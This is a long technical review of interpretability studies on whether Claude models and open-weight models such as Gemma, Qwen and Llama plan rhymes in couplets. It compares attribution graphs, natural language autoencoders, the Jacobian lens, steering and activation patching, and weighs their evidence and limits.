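The 70% measures how often a researcher can impose an ending, not how often Haiku plans one. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the transcoder may lack features for some planned words, or that Haiku may not always plan. The injection experiment can't show which explanation is right, because an injected feature could work just as well in a poem where Haiku would not have planned an ending on its own.

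### Does Haiku work the way the graph suggests?

The most serious concern about the method is that the transcoder may learn to produce the right outputs through a different computation from the model's. Ameisen and colleagues call this a failure of *mechanistic faithfulness*. Because certain things usually occur together in ordinary text, two networks can give the same outputs on it while computing them differently. A graph of one network's computation would then misrepresent the other's.

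Editing Haiku itself partly addresses this. Changes along the "rabbit" features' directions in the real model alter the rhyme as predicted, in several different ways and with sensible results. There would be no reason to expect this if the features were an artefact of the copy. Lindsey and colleagues also fixed their labels and groupings before they measured any effects, which left them less room to fit their explanation to the results.

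But some of the agreement between edits and graphs is automatic. A feature in the transcoder writes to many layers, so the researchers have to choose the last layer the edit applies to. Up to that layer, they clamp the activations at their edited values to prevent side effects. Any direct effect on another feature within this range has to match the graph, whether or not the graph is right about Haiku. For example, when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the rhyme features, the activity of the "rabbit" and "habit" features fell to less than a tenth of its normal level. If those candidate features lie within the clamped range, the drop was partly guaranteed, which makes it weaker evidence that the rhyme features drive them. Above the chosen layer, Haiku's own computation determines the effects of the edit, so the results can contradict the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight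 to changes in the words that Haiku writes.

Those words are a coarse test of a detailed graph, and many different circuits could pass it. Ameisen and colleagues usually edit whole groups of features at once, try several layers and use the one with the largest effect, and then check that the effects go in the expected direction. In more systematic checks, they applied the same small changes to the copy and to the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies then grew substantially from layer to layer. So there is good reason to believe that features at the newline influence the ending and the phrase before it, but less reason to trust each link in the chain from the sound of "it" to "say rabbit", especially the long links.

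Predictions from graphs have also failed outright. Based on the graph in another case study in the same paper, activating a feature for unfamiliar names should have made Haiku decline to answer, but it didn't. Lindsey and colleagues report that such failures were uncommon across their cases.

The method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and the paper's cases are drawn from those successes. Lindsey and colleagues therefore claim only that these mechanisms exist in the examples shown, though they think planning in poems is probably more widespread. The selection matters less for showing that Haiku can plan a rhyme than it would for estimating how often it does, because one couplet is enough if the account of that couplet is right.

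The couplet also suits the method because it is short and has an obvious word to start from. An attribution graph explains one output token at a time, and the team hadn't scaled the method to prompts longer than about a hundred tokens. It also works poorly when a response depends on a long chain of reasoning with no single decisive word. Planning over a paragraph or a program would be much harder to find this way, so the absence of graphs showing such planning in Haiku is little evidence that it plans nothing longer than a line.

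## Do newer methods find the same planning in later Claude models?

In 2026 Anthropic published two methods that, unlike attribution graphs, translate a single activation into text. A *natural language autoencoder* describes the activation in a few short paragraphs, and the *Jacobian lens* converts it into a ranked list of words. Anthropic used both to look for planned rhymes in Claude models newer than Claude 3.5 Haiku.

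### Describing an activation in words

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built each autoencoder from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the *verbalizer*, receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector, with the activation inserted in place of one token. It writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The second copy, the *reconstructor*, reads only this explanation and has to rebuild the activation from it. Training both copies reduces the average squared distance between the original activation *h* and the reconstruction *ĥ*:

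loss = E ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

E is the average over activations from a large collection of text and over the explanations the verbalizer generates for them. The reconstructor is trained with ordinary regression, and the verbalizer with reinforcement learning that gives a higher reward to explanations that lead to a closer reconstruction.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score the reconstruction by the share of variance it explains, 1 − loss / E ‖*h* − *h̄*‖², where *h̄* is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

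The loss doesn't require the explanation to be true or even readable, so a secret code would work just as well if the reconstructor could decode it. To avoid this, the team first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far during reinforcement learning. The first step alone was enough for a score of 0.3 to 0.4. The team also checked for codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

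The summaries came from prompting Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" as it predicts the next part of a passage. The verbalizer therefore learned from the start to write about likely continuations, which matters for any claim about planning.

### From "rabbit" to "mouse" in Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the carrot couplet that Lindsey and colleagues used, and had the verbalizer explain the activation at the newline. The explanation mentions a rabbit in all five paragraphs and includes possible endings such as "For that is the habit of a rabbit". "Rabbit" and "habit" were also Haiku's two candidates. Anthropic's public summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, describes the result as Claude planning possible rhymes in advance.

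By itself, the explanation is weak evidence. The verbalizer started as a copy of Opus 4.6, which is good at rhyming, so it might come up with "rabbit" from an activation that represented only a carrot, a couplet and the sound of "grab it". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could infer things that the activation doesn't contain. The explanation also has clear errors. It quotes a line about painting in a white jacket that appears nowhere in the prompt, and it gives "rabbit" as the final token before the newline, although the first line ends in "it". The second error confuses a word the model may write later with one already in the text, and a study of planning has to tell these apart.

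So they tested the explanation with an intervention. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two reconstructions, Δ, gave them a direction for steering. They added it to the real activation at the newline, in one layer:

*h* → *h* + α ‖*h*‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

α sets the length of the push relative to the activation. When α was 0.5 or higher, no lines ended in "rabbit", and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house", about equally often. One line changed from "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" to "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Neither new ending rhymes with "grab it", so the edit overrode the rhyme set up by the first line, even though that line was still in Opus's context. The "green" edit had done the same in Haiku.

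The steering succeeded only about half the time. Even at the stronger settings, fewer than 80% of the lines ended in "mouse" or "house", because some became partly incoherent. For example, Opus wrote "that of a mouse. (Slightly humorous context intended)" and "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the edit doesn't produce a fully coherent alternative plan. They suggest that the plan may matter most in a different layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may be reproduced imperfectly by the reconstructor.

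Another possibility is that the edit makes "mouse" and "house" more likely everywhere, without changing a plan. The line about the mouse in the house of a cat looks like what that would produce. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this concern and answer it with a different experiment, in which they changed "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation and Opus switched from even numbers to odd ones. That edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it must have worked through its meaning. But the "mouse" edit may not have worked the same way. Repeating it at other tokens, as Lindsey and colleagues did with "green", would be a more direct test.

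The steering also tests the reconstructor more than the verbalizer. A researcher could write descriptions of a rabbit poem and a mouse poem by hand, and the reconstructor would turn them into a similar direction. If adding that direction changed the rhyme, that would show that the newline can influence the ending, but not that the verbalizer had correctly detected a plan to write "rabbit".

A stricter test failed in Opus. The team replaced the whole activation at the newline with the reconstruction from the edited explanation, scaled to the original length, and the model's behaviour didn't change. This may be because the autoencoder works on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The patch leaves the lower layers at the newline unchanged, so the original plan may still reach later tokens through them. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, where Lindsey and colleagues had already located the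 planning, the same kind of patch in that layer consistently produced "mouse". This confirms the Haiku finding with a second method, which replaces the activation instead of steering it strongly, but the evidence for Opus is weaker.

### How much of an explanation is true?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied the invented details by running the Opus autoencoder on ordinary text and having another model check the explanations against it. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations. For example, the explanation for a text about Korean historical records included a specific chronicle that doesn't appear in the text. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The team therefore recommends reading explanations for their themes. "Rabbit" does fairly well by that standard because it dominates the explanation,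 though repetition within one explanation isn't the same as repetition across tokens. The check also covers only claims about the text, which a reader can verify, and not claims about the model, such as what it plans to write.

A high reconstruction score doesn't show that an autoencoder's explanations are accurate. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an autoencoder for the small open model Qwen2.5-7B whose initial training used entirely implausible statements. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as the normal version, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that users still judge explanations mainly by this score.

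More training may not help either. In the Claude autoencoders, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while the quality of the writing declined. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in autoencoders trained on three families of open models, explanations contained more invented claims as training went on under the standard objective. The increase was slower when the verbalizer was trained to narrow down the whole range of activations that fit an explanation, instead of aiming at a single reconstruction. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that long training can lower performance on some tests of whether explanations reveal what a model knows. It also extends the method to use several layers and tokens at once, which could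 help if a plan is spread out, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect.

### The Jacobian lens

The second method has no verbalizer that could make things up. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the effect of a small change. If a researcher slightly alters the activation *h* at token *t*, the change passes through the remaining layers and slightly alters the final-layer activation *z*, both at that token and, through attention, at later tokens *t′*. For small changes this relationship is nearly linear, so a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes it. Gurnee and colleagues compute the matrix for many pairs of tokens in 1,000 passages of ordinary text and take the average:

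*J* = E [ ∂*z*(*t′*) / ∂*h*(*t*) ], over all *t′* ≥ *t*

Each layer has its own *J*. To read an activation, they multiply it by *J* and then apply the model's usual last steps, a normalisation and the output matrix *W*:

lens(*h*) = softmax( *W* · norm( *J h* ) )

The top words on the list are those that such an activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later, on average across many contexts. The averaging is meant to separate a general readiness to write a word from the activation's effect in one particular passage.

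An older method, the *logit lens*, leaves out *J* and applies the last steps directly to a middle layer. This works well in late layers, where activations have nearly the same format as the output. The *tuned lens* uses a matrix trained to predict the model's final output, and it tends to return the next token rather than intermediate results. On a set of poems where the next token was only a line break, the tuned lens recovered almost none of the planned rhymes, and the Jacobian lens did substantially better than the logit lens.

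### From "fight" to "light" in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night,". At the start of the second line, the lens already showed "fight", and Sonnet then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight."

Each token in the vocabulary has a direction in each layer, given by its row of the matrix *WJ*. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's components along the "fight" and "light" directions and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The word after "Prepared to face the" then changed from "coming" to "morning", and the line ended in "morning light".

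Sonnet wrote "morning" before "light", even though "morning" was not one of the two words exchanged. If the edit had only pushed Sonnet to write "light", we would expect "light" to come next. This is evidence of backward planning, like the change from "like a starving rabbit" to "a powerful habit" in Haiku. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda (2026) also interprets the result as the model representing the last word and then working out which word would naturally come before it. Nanda leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind and wrote the review at Anthropic's request.

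This result comes from one couplet, and there are two other reasons for caution. Gurnee and colleagues made the exchange at every token, including the one just before "morning", so the result shows that the coming rhyme affects the next word, but not that Sonnet had stored the rhyme at the newline. Also, "light" and "morning" often occur together, so the "light" direction may itself contain some "morning".

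Gurnee and colleagues examined that second problem in a larger experiment on factual questions. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to get from the description to "spider" and from there to 8. When they exchanged "spider" for "ant", Sonnet's answer changed to 6. They tried this on 50 such questions, with a randomly chosen replacement from the same category each time, and counted how often the matching new answer became the most likely one:

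| Model | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% |

Exchanging the intermediate concept, here the animal, took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier than exchanging the answers. If the "spider" direction worked only because it contained some "8", both exchanges should take effect at the same depth. The model therefore seems to use the animal before it has computed the answer. The equivalent check for the couplet would compare exchanging "fight" and "light" with directly exchanging "coming" and "morning".

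The swaps work unevenly. In another test, the team swapped a word such as "France" for "China" in prompts that asked for different facts about it, and 76 of 192 attempts gave the right new answer. Swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 cases, and none of the swaps between numbers did. Failures were most common when the lens had shown the original word only weakly, so a failed swap may mean only that the lens has the wrong direction for that concept.

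### Is the lens independent evidence of planning?

The definition of the lens already refers to future words. The "fight" direction is the one that, on average, makes a model more likely to write "fight" now or later. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues make a similar point in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, noting that the method was built to capture what the model can report. It would be unsurprising, then, if pushing an activation along the "fight" direction produced more lines ending in "fight", and that result alone would add little to the case for forward planning.

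The definition doesn't guarantee that "fight" will be active at the start of this particular line. Gurnee and colleagues computed *J* from ordinary text and didn't train it to find rhymes, so it can't have memorised couplets as a probe might. But "fight" is also associated with a marching soldier, and the lens might show it for that reason, just as a carrot might activate "rabbit". The lens lists words without their roles, so it can't distinguish a word planned for the end of the line from one that merely fits the subject. It can also show words that the model never writes, such as "orange" when a model has to think of citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence.

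One way to reduce the circularity is to compute *J* only from effects on the current token. Gurnee and colleagues tried this and other variants, and their qualitative results held up. But Nanda points out that in their tests, the single-token variants did only slightly better than the logit lens. So most of the Jacobian lens's measured advantage comes from counting effects on later tokens. Counting those effects makes the lens better at finding planned words, but it also makes it less surprising that the lens finds them.

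The change from "coming" to "morning" is more informative than the readout, because the definition of the lens doesn't determine how the words before a rhyme adapt to it.

An empty readout is hard to interpret too. The lens has one direction per token, so it may miss a planned word that the model writes as several tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also stresses this limit. The lens also misses some information that models certainly use, such as the running character count when Sonnet wraps text at a fixed width.

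### Results from outside Anthropic

Jack Lindsey is an author of the Haiku study and of both papers on the newer methods, so the three results are less independent than their different methods suggest. Outside researchers have tried the lens on open models.

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia computed one for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 passages. They reproduced several of the findings, including those on multilingual prompts, but the arithmetic experiment failed, as did the poetry experiment, which bears most directly on planned rhymes. Nanda thinks experimenter error or the weaker model could plausibly explain this. On the two-step factual questions, exchanging the answers always worked better than exchanging the intermediate concepts. Gurnee and colleagues had ruled out this pattern in Claude, in a check that supports the poetry experiment. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, with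 pairs such as France and Paris that lie close together in the model.

Simpler readings have held up better, at least in some models. *J-Space* (2026), a Hugging Face article, applies the Jacobian lens to Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. For a prompt about the animal that spins webs, "spiders" ranked first in layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. In Minerva-7B, *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found slightly more unspoken words with the Jacobian lens than with the logit lens at every depth, and concluded that the Jacobian lens is more useful for reading activations than for changing them. Nanda likewise expects errors in the directions to matter more for interventions than for reading. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that in GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers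 tested, whether it was computed from 30 passages or 150. Part of that test measured how highly each lens ranked the correct answer, and the Jacobian lens was also the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token in Claude. But in GPT-2 it also did worse than the logit lens on the task where its theory predicts an advantage.

Nanda's group did find that at the line break after "the drummer boy marched in line," the lens on Qwen showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean", followed by "song" or "poem". It showed the same tokens on crossword clues and other ambiguous text. When the group steered against them while Qwen continued a rhyming poem, Qwen recognised less often that it should rhyme. The group had picked the prompts by hand, and steering at any single token had no effect. Still, the results suggest that part of what a model does at a line break is recognise that it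 is reading verse, which it would have to do before it could plan a rhyme.

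## Do open-weight models plan a rhyme, or look back at the word they must rhyme with?

The weights of the Qwen, Gemma and Llama models are public, so anyone with enough computing power can edit their activations. In three studies from 2026, researchers edited activations while the models wrote rhyming couplets, and they reached different conclusions. Maar and colleagues call planning universal in models with at least 1 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen report that Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters seldom plan a line around its rhyme. Ma and Rui replaced the activation at the newline in 14 models, and only Gemma 3 27B reliably changed its rhyme.

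Instead of planning a rhyme, a model could look back, attending to the word it must rhyme with only when the second line is nearly over. Editing that word would change the rhyme whether the model plans or looks back.

### One couplet, two explanations

Maar and colleagues gave Gemma 2 9B the line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick". After "And stood for years, enduring", the model's favoured ending was "every trick". When they steered the model at the newline toward words that rhyme with "rain", its favoured ending became "sun and rain".

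If Gemma plans at the newline, it represents the "ick" sound there, and perhaps the word "trick", and chooses every word from "And" onward partly to make that ending fit. Steering replaces the "ick" sound with "ain", and a house that stands for years in all weathers leads naturally to "rain". If this is right, steering should change the wording early in the line. The words before the rhyme should also help a reader who has never seen the first line guess the rhyme word.

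Now suppose Gemma looks back. It writes "And stood for years, enduring" because sturdy houses last for years. Near the end of the line, attention heads fetch the "ick" sound from "brick", and Gemma must produce an "ick" word that fits what it has already written. "Trick" is the best available, although it makes little sense as something a house endures.

Some of Gemma's other endings for this couplet look more like the result of looking back than of planning. Without steering, it also wrote "a steadfast trick", "impervious to trick" and "a testament to stick". In a separate test, a different kind of steering vector pushed Gemma toward words that rhyme with "core", and one line read "And stood for years, a testament to yore". The line that ended in "stick" began with the same seven words, so the rhyme affected only the last word in that pair.

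"Sun and rain" is harder to explain this way. "Sun" comes two words before the rhyme and doesn't rhyme with "rain", so Gemma apparently chose it because "sun and" leads to "rain". The coming rhyme must have had an effect by the time Gemma had written "enduring". But Gemma could have chosen "rain" at that point rather than at the newline. It could have looked back at the sound it had to rhyme with, chosen "rain", and then written "sun and" to lead up to it. That would still be planning, over three words instead of a whole line. So the dispute is partly about how early in the line the rhyme starts to affect the choice of words.

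### Changing the rhyme at the cue

Maar and colleagues ran the broadest test. They chose ten rhyme families and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each, using 85 to compute the steering vectors and 20 to test them. They then steered 23 Gemma, Qwen and Llama models between 20 pairs of families, always at a single token, and sampled 50 second lines for each test line, which gives 1,000 couplets per pair for each model. Most of the models came in both a base version and one trained further to follow instructions. The computing cost about $600 to $800, according to the project's page on the funding site Manifund.

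Steering at the cue worked in every model. In most of them, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the original rhyme had without steering. The steered rate was much lower only in the models that rhymed worst without steering, the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B. Maar and colleagues used the layer and position where steering worked best for each pair. This inflates the rates somewhat, but it can't explain why the new rhyme appeared about as often as the original.

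The researchers also considered whether the vector might just be making a shared final token more likely, without involving sound. This could happen if all the words in a rhyme family ended in the same token. But 51% to 72% of the rhyming words are single tokens, depending on the model family, so many of them have no final token in common. The results hardly changed when the researchers kept only first lines whose last word is a single token in every model.

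Hanna and Ameisen reached a lower rate with a different kind of edit. They had Qwen3-32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics and had five smaller Qwen3 models complete the couplets. Qwen3-14B rhymed 60% of the time, or 80% counting pairs such as "craze" and "page" that share only a vowel. Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to find the features that represent each rhyme's sound. Qwen3 tends to represent a rhyme such as "ayed" with one feature for the vowel and another for the final consonant. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the original sound's features by −3 and added another couplet's sound features at 7 times their usual strength.

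In couplets that the larger models had originally rhymed, this edit produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, or up to 60% if shared vowels also count. Their automatic search missed many sound features, so part of the original sound probably survived the edit. That may be why the edit produced the new rhyme less often than Maar and colleagues' vector, which includes everything that differs on average between two families.

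Ma and Rui instead patched the cue, the word the model must rhyme with. They used five pairs of prompts, such as "fright" and "fear", and sampled 20 lines for each. When they replaced the cue's activation in all layers at once, the new rhyme appeared in 42% to 90% of lines in every model with at least 3 billion parameters.

The sound represented at the cue therefore controls the rhyme in nearly all of these models. The cue's activation has to represent how "brick" sounds whether or not the model has a plan, so editing it could predictably change the rhyme even without one. This makes the cue an exception to Maar and colleagues' argument that editing an early activation can't predictably change a later word unless the activation represents the plan.

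Jacopin raises a separate objection to comparing the 23 models. The steering vectors range in length from 4.0 in a 1-billion-parameter Llama to 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B, so multiplying them all by 1.5 changes the models' activations by very different amounts. In a small replication, steering halved the rhyme rate of Llama 3.2 3B, from 60% to 30%, but raised that of Gemma 2 2B. The effect also depends on how large a vector is relative to the model's activations, which differ in size between models. Jacopin also applied the vector at a fixed depth, four-fifths of the way through the layers, while Maar and colleagues picked the best layer for each model and found that steering at the cue usually works in lower layers. The objection is a reason not to rank models by how well steering works on them, but it doesn't refute the finding that the cue can be steered.

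### Changing the rhyme at the newline

An edit at the newline doesn't change the word the model must rhyme with, so it shouldn't affect the rhyme if the model only looks back at that word.

Ma and Rui first tested whether a probe could detect the coming rhyme at the newline, on average eight tokens before the model wrote it. In the largest model of each family, the probe did clearly better there than at the first token of the second line. This gap grew with model size. In Gemma 3 it rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion, while in the smaller Qwen and Llama models it was indistinguishable from zero. The probe results alone would suggest that all three families develop planning at the newline as they get larger.

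Patching gave a different answer. These are some of the results when Ma and Rui replaced the activation in all layers at once:

| Model | New rhyme after patching the cue | New rhyme after patching the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, a probe can read the rhyme at the newline, but replacing the activation there has almost no effect. The newline attends to the cue and picks up its sound, but the rest of the line seems to get the sound directly from the cue.

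Patching or steering at the newline changed the rhyme in Gemma 3 27B, but neither worked in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. When Ma and Rui patched Gemma one layer at a time, patching the cue had a strong effect in the early layers, but the effect fell sharply around layer 30 of 62. The effect of patching the newline rose at the same depth and peaked at layer 33, where it produced the new rhyme in 63% of lines. This figure is very uncertain because they used only five pairs of prompts. Its 95% interval is 48% to 78%, and the rates for single pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. Their steering experiment used many more prompts, and steering at the newline also worked there, producing the new rhyme in 85% to 95% of lines in layers 30 to 40.

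Ma and Rui then looked for the attention heads that carry the sound from the cue to the newline. Three heads in layers 28 and 30 put at least 95% of their attention on the cue. Copying the output of the top one, two or three heads from the other run had almost no effect, but copying the top five gave the new rhyme in 46% of lines. In a stricter version, they changed only the cue, recorded what these five heads wrote at the newline, and inserted only that output into an otherwise normal run. The new rhyme appeared in 57% of lines, which is 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation at layer 33. Random sets of heads had no effect, and neither did copying the outputs of the multi-layer perceptrons.

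This is good evidence that Gemma 3 27B stores something at the newline and later uses it in preference to the cue, which it can still attend to. It is weaker evidence that Gemma has chosen a word there. The five heads that read the cue and write at the newline could be moving only the "ight" of "fright" two tokens to the right. If Gemma picked "night" at the newline, some later step would have to turn the sound into a word, and the perceptrons are a likely place for it. They could still do this after the heads deliver the new sound, so the patch doesn't rule it out, but the results can be explained without it.

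Maar and colleagues found that steering toward a particular word worked less well than steering between rhyme families. They computed vectors meant to make a line end in "light" or "night", and added them at the newline after a first line ending in "tight". Both words rhyme with "tight", so the vectors had to affect the choice of word rather than the sound. They changed the frequency of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. Maar and colleagues suggest that planning a specific word may emerge in larger models. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, Lindsey and colleagues found features for the specific words "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline.

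Like Ma and Rui, Maar and colleagues found that few models respond to steering at the newline. The effect was pronounced only in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B, a model that Ma and Rui didn't test. Maar and colleagues also found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that responds to words rhyming with "night". In a sample of 100 couplets with that rhyme, the feature was typically active at the newline after the first line but not after the second, when the rhyme was no longer needed. This suggests that the feature isn't just responding to the sound of the preceding word, since both lines end with that sound. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B isn't active at newlines, which fits the finding that steering at the newline fails in that model.

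Even Gemma 3 27B seems able to get the rhyme from either the newline or the cue. When Maar and colleagues blocked attention to only one of them, the model still rhymed well. It failed only when they blocked both, although its lines led up to their rhymes best when they blocked neither. When the newline and the cue conflict, the model seems to rely more on the newline.

Small models show no such second route. Jacopin tested Gemma 2 2B with pairs of poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line, and copied the activations at the newline after that word from one poem into the other, in every layer. Of 1,260 fourth lines, 11 rhymed with the word from the poem the activations came from, compared with 4 without the copying. The experiment could have detected a rate as low as 1.4%. The newline activations differed between the two poems, so they contain some information about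 the word, but Gemma 2 2B doesn't use it to choose the rhyme.

Jacopin also steered several small models at the newline using features for particular words, and had them write the whole next line. Across 8,640 lines, including unsteered ones for comparison, the rhyme never changed to match the injected word. Instead, the models wrote the injected word immediately. With the feature for "around" injected in Gemma 2 2B, 703 of 720 lines began with "around", as in "Around the beach he soon found out", which still has the rhyme the poem called for. These features mainly make a word more likely as the next token, so they may have been the wrong ones for changing a plan. The patching result is stronger because patching replaces the whole activation and doesn't depend on finding the right feature.

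Size can't fully explain these differences. Editing the newline works in Gemma 2 9B but not in Gemma 2 2B, as we would expect if larger models plan more. But it fails in Gemma 3 12B, which is larger than Gemma 2 9B. It also works in Gemma 3 27B but fails in Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twice as large. Ma and Rui leave open whether the architecture or the training of Gemma 3 27B makes the difference.

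### How late does the rhyme take effect?

In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced the change in the brick couplet's ending to two attention heads, one in layer 30 and one in layer 31. They steered the model at the newline in layer 27 and looked for points around the middle of the second line where steering strongly changed the next word. After "enduring", the unsteered model was about 13 times as likely to write "every" as "sun", but steering made "sun" about 240 times as likely as "every".

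They then turned the steering off and replaced only the outputs of the two heads at "enduring" with those from the steered run. This made "sun" about 100 times as likely as "every". It recovered 89% of the steering's effect, measured in logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. In three other couplets, the same replacement recovered 59%, 66% and 93%. The perceptrons in layers 30 to 39 then turn the sound into predictions of particular words.

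Both heads attend to the cue and the newline throughout the second line, but they usually make a large difference only toward its end. Gemma thus has access to the sound from the first word but makes little use of it until late. The evidence comes from four couplets, which the team picked at points where steering had a strong effect, but for those couplets it suggests that Gemma looks back from a few words before the rhyme.

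Hanna and Ameisen found much the same in Qwen3. They computed circuits for up to 100 successful couplets per model. In one example, Qwen3-14B followed "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". There is little sign of planning early in the second line. About halfway through, features that respond near the end of a line of poetry become active. They direct attention to the end of the first line, which other features mark, and this brings the "ayed" sound into the second line. Features for that sound stay active until the model writes "laid".

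Several edits support this account. When Hanna and Ameisen amplified the near-end features early in the second line, the larger models rhymed more than two tokens too soon, and sometimes several times in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they reversed these features, fewer than 20% of lines rhymed, though all had rhymed before the edit. Reversing the features that mark the end of the first line had a similar effect. They also found the five heads whose attention to the first line depended most on the near-end features, and redirected that attention elsewhere. The models then rhymed less often, but the drop was smaller than after the other edits, so other heads probably carry some of the sound too.

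The model used a different circuit for a few couplets. Before Qwen3-14B ended a line with "in the night", a feature that promotes the word "night" was already active. Hanna and Ameisen call such features "say X" features, where X is the promoted word. These features often appear with rhymes that need some setup, which suggests the model may use them to plan a short phrase.

To test this, the researchers amplified "say X" features while the models continued fragments of children's stories that gave them no reason to write those words. One story normally continued "She saw a cat and started to follow it". With the "night" feature amplified, it became "She saw a cat in the night". The "dream" feature led to phrases such as "recurring dream". For each continuation, the researchers checked whether X appeared, whether the text was coherent up to that point, and whether the words before X had changed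 to suit it. Even in Qwen3-14B, which had the highest rate, only about 10% of continuations met all three conditions.

The success rate is low, but the edit is crude, since the features had to work in stories with no rhyme to complete. The successes show that a representation of "night" can make Qwen3 write "in the" first, but not how often this happens in couplets, where "say X" features appeared in only a small minority of circuits.

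### Does the line lead up to its rhyme?

Maar and colleagues' regeneration test addresses this question most directly. The model has to supply the second line's last word without seeing the first line. If the rhyme had not influenced the second line's earlier words, the model should find the right rhyme family only by chance.

All 23 models did better than chance, which Maar and colleagues estimate from how often the models produced words from the other families. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models better than base models. Unless something besides the rhyme makes the lines predictable, the above-chance results rule out the simplest version of looking back, in which only the final word depends on the rhyme.

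A model could pass the test by using the couplet's subject, without considering sound. First lines that end in "night" or "bright" are often about the sky, so their second lines will be too, and "light" is a likely last word for a line about the sky. Comparing with other rhyme families doesn't remove the problem, because first lines written for those rhymes will tend to have other subjects.

The steered version is a better test because the rhyme changes while the subject stays roughly the same. For example, the first line still ends in "brick", but the model writes toward "rain". Maar and colleagues also removed the first line of these couplets, and the models regenerated the new rhyme family nearly as often as they had regenerated the original one without steering. So steering must have changed more than the final word.

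The steering vector may still carry some meaning. "Night", "light" and "bright" are related in meaning as well as sound, so averaging over first lines that end in such words could push the second line toward images of light. The team reduced this risk by balancing the words in the lines they used to compute the vectors. Many of their other rhyme families, such as "it" and "ow", have no obvious theme. In Gemma 3 27B, the steered and unsteered rates were also close for individual families, so the result doesn't seem to depend on a few families with a shared meaning.

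But the regeneration test can't show how early the model began preparing the rhyme. If the last word were missing from "And stood for years, enduring sun and rain", nearly anyone would fill in "rain" because of the two words before it. A model that looked back at the rhyme word when it reached "enduring" and then planned the last three words would pass as easily as one that planned the whole line from the newline.

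Maar and colleagues have some evidence of earlier effects. They fed the models finished couplets and compared the next-word predictions with and without steering. In one couplet, they steered Gemma 3 27B from the "ee" rhymes toward "ight". After "Now", the first word of the second line, the model's top prediction changed from "it" to "all". The probabilities with and without steering were still similar there, and diverged widely only at a comma later in the line. The rhyme can therefore slightly affect how a line opens, but the example doesn't show whether "all" leads to an "ight" word any better than "it" does.

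Hanna and Ameisen tested the same step in another way and found little evidence that the model prepares for a rhyme earlier in the line. For each couplet, they compared the original second line with one the model wrote while being steered toward a new rhyme. They removed the last word from both lines and had the model complete each one, keeping the first line in place and still steering toward the new rhyme. If the model had prepared for the new rhyme while writing the steered line, it should have produced that rhyme more often after the steered line than after the original. It did so about equally often after both.

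Hanna and Ameisen also gave the models the steered lines with the steering turned off. The models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, even though they had written these lines while being steered toward a different one. So any preparation for the new rhyme in these lines often didn't stop the model from looking back at the cue and using the old rhyme. The rate was near 100% after the original lines, but this comparison isn't very informative because the researchers had kept only couplets that rhymed in the first place.

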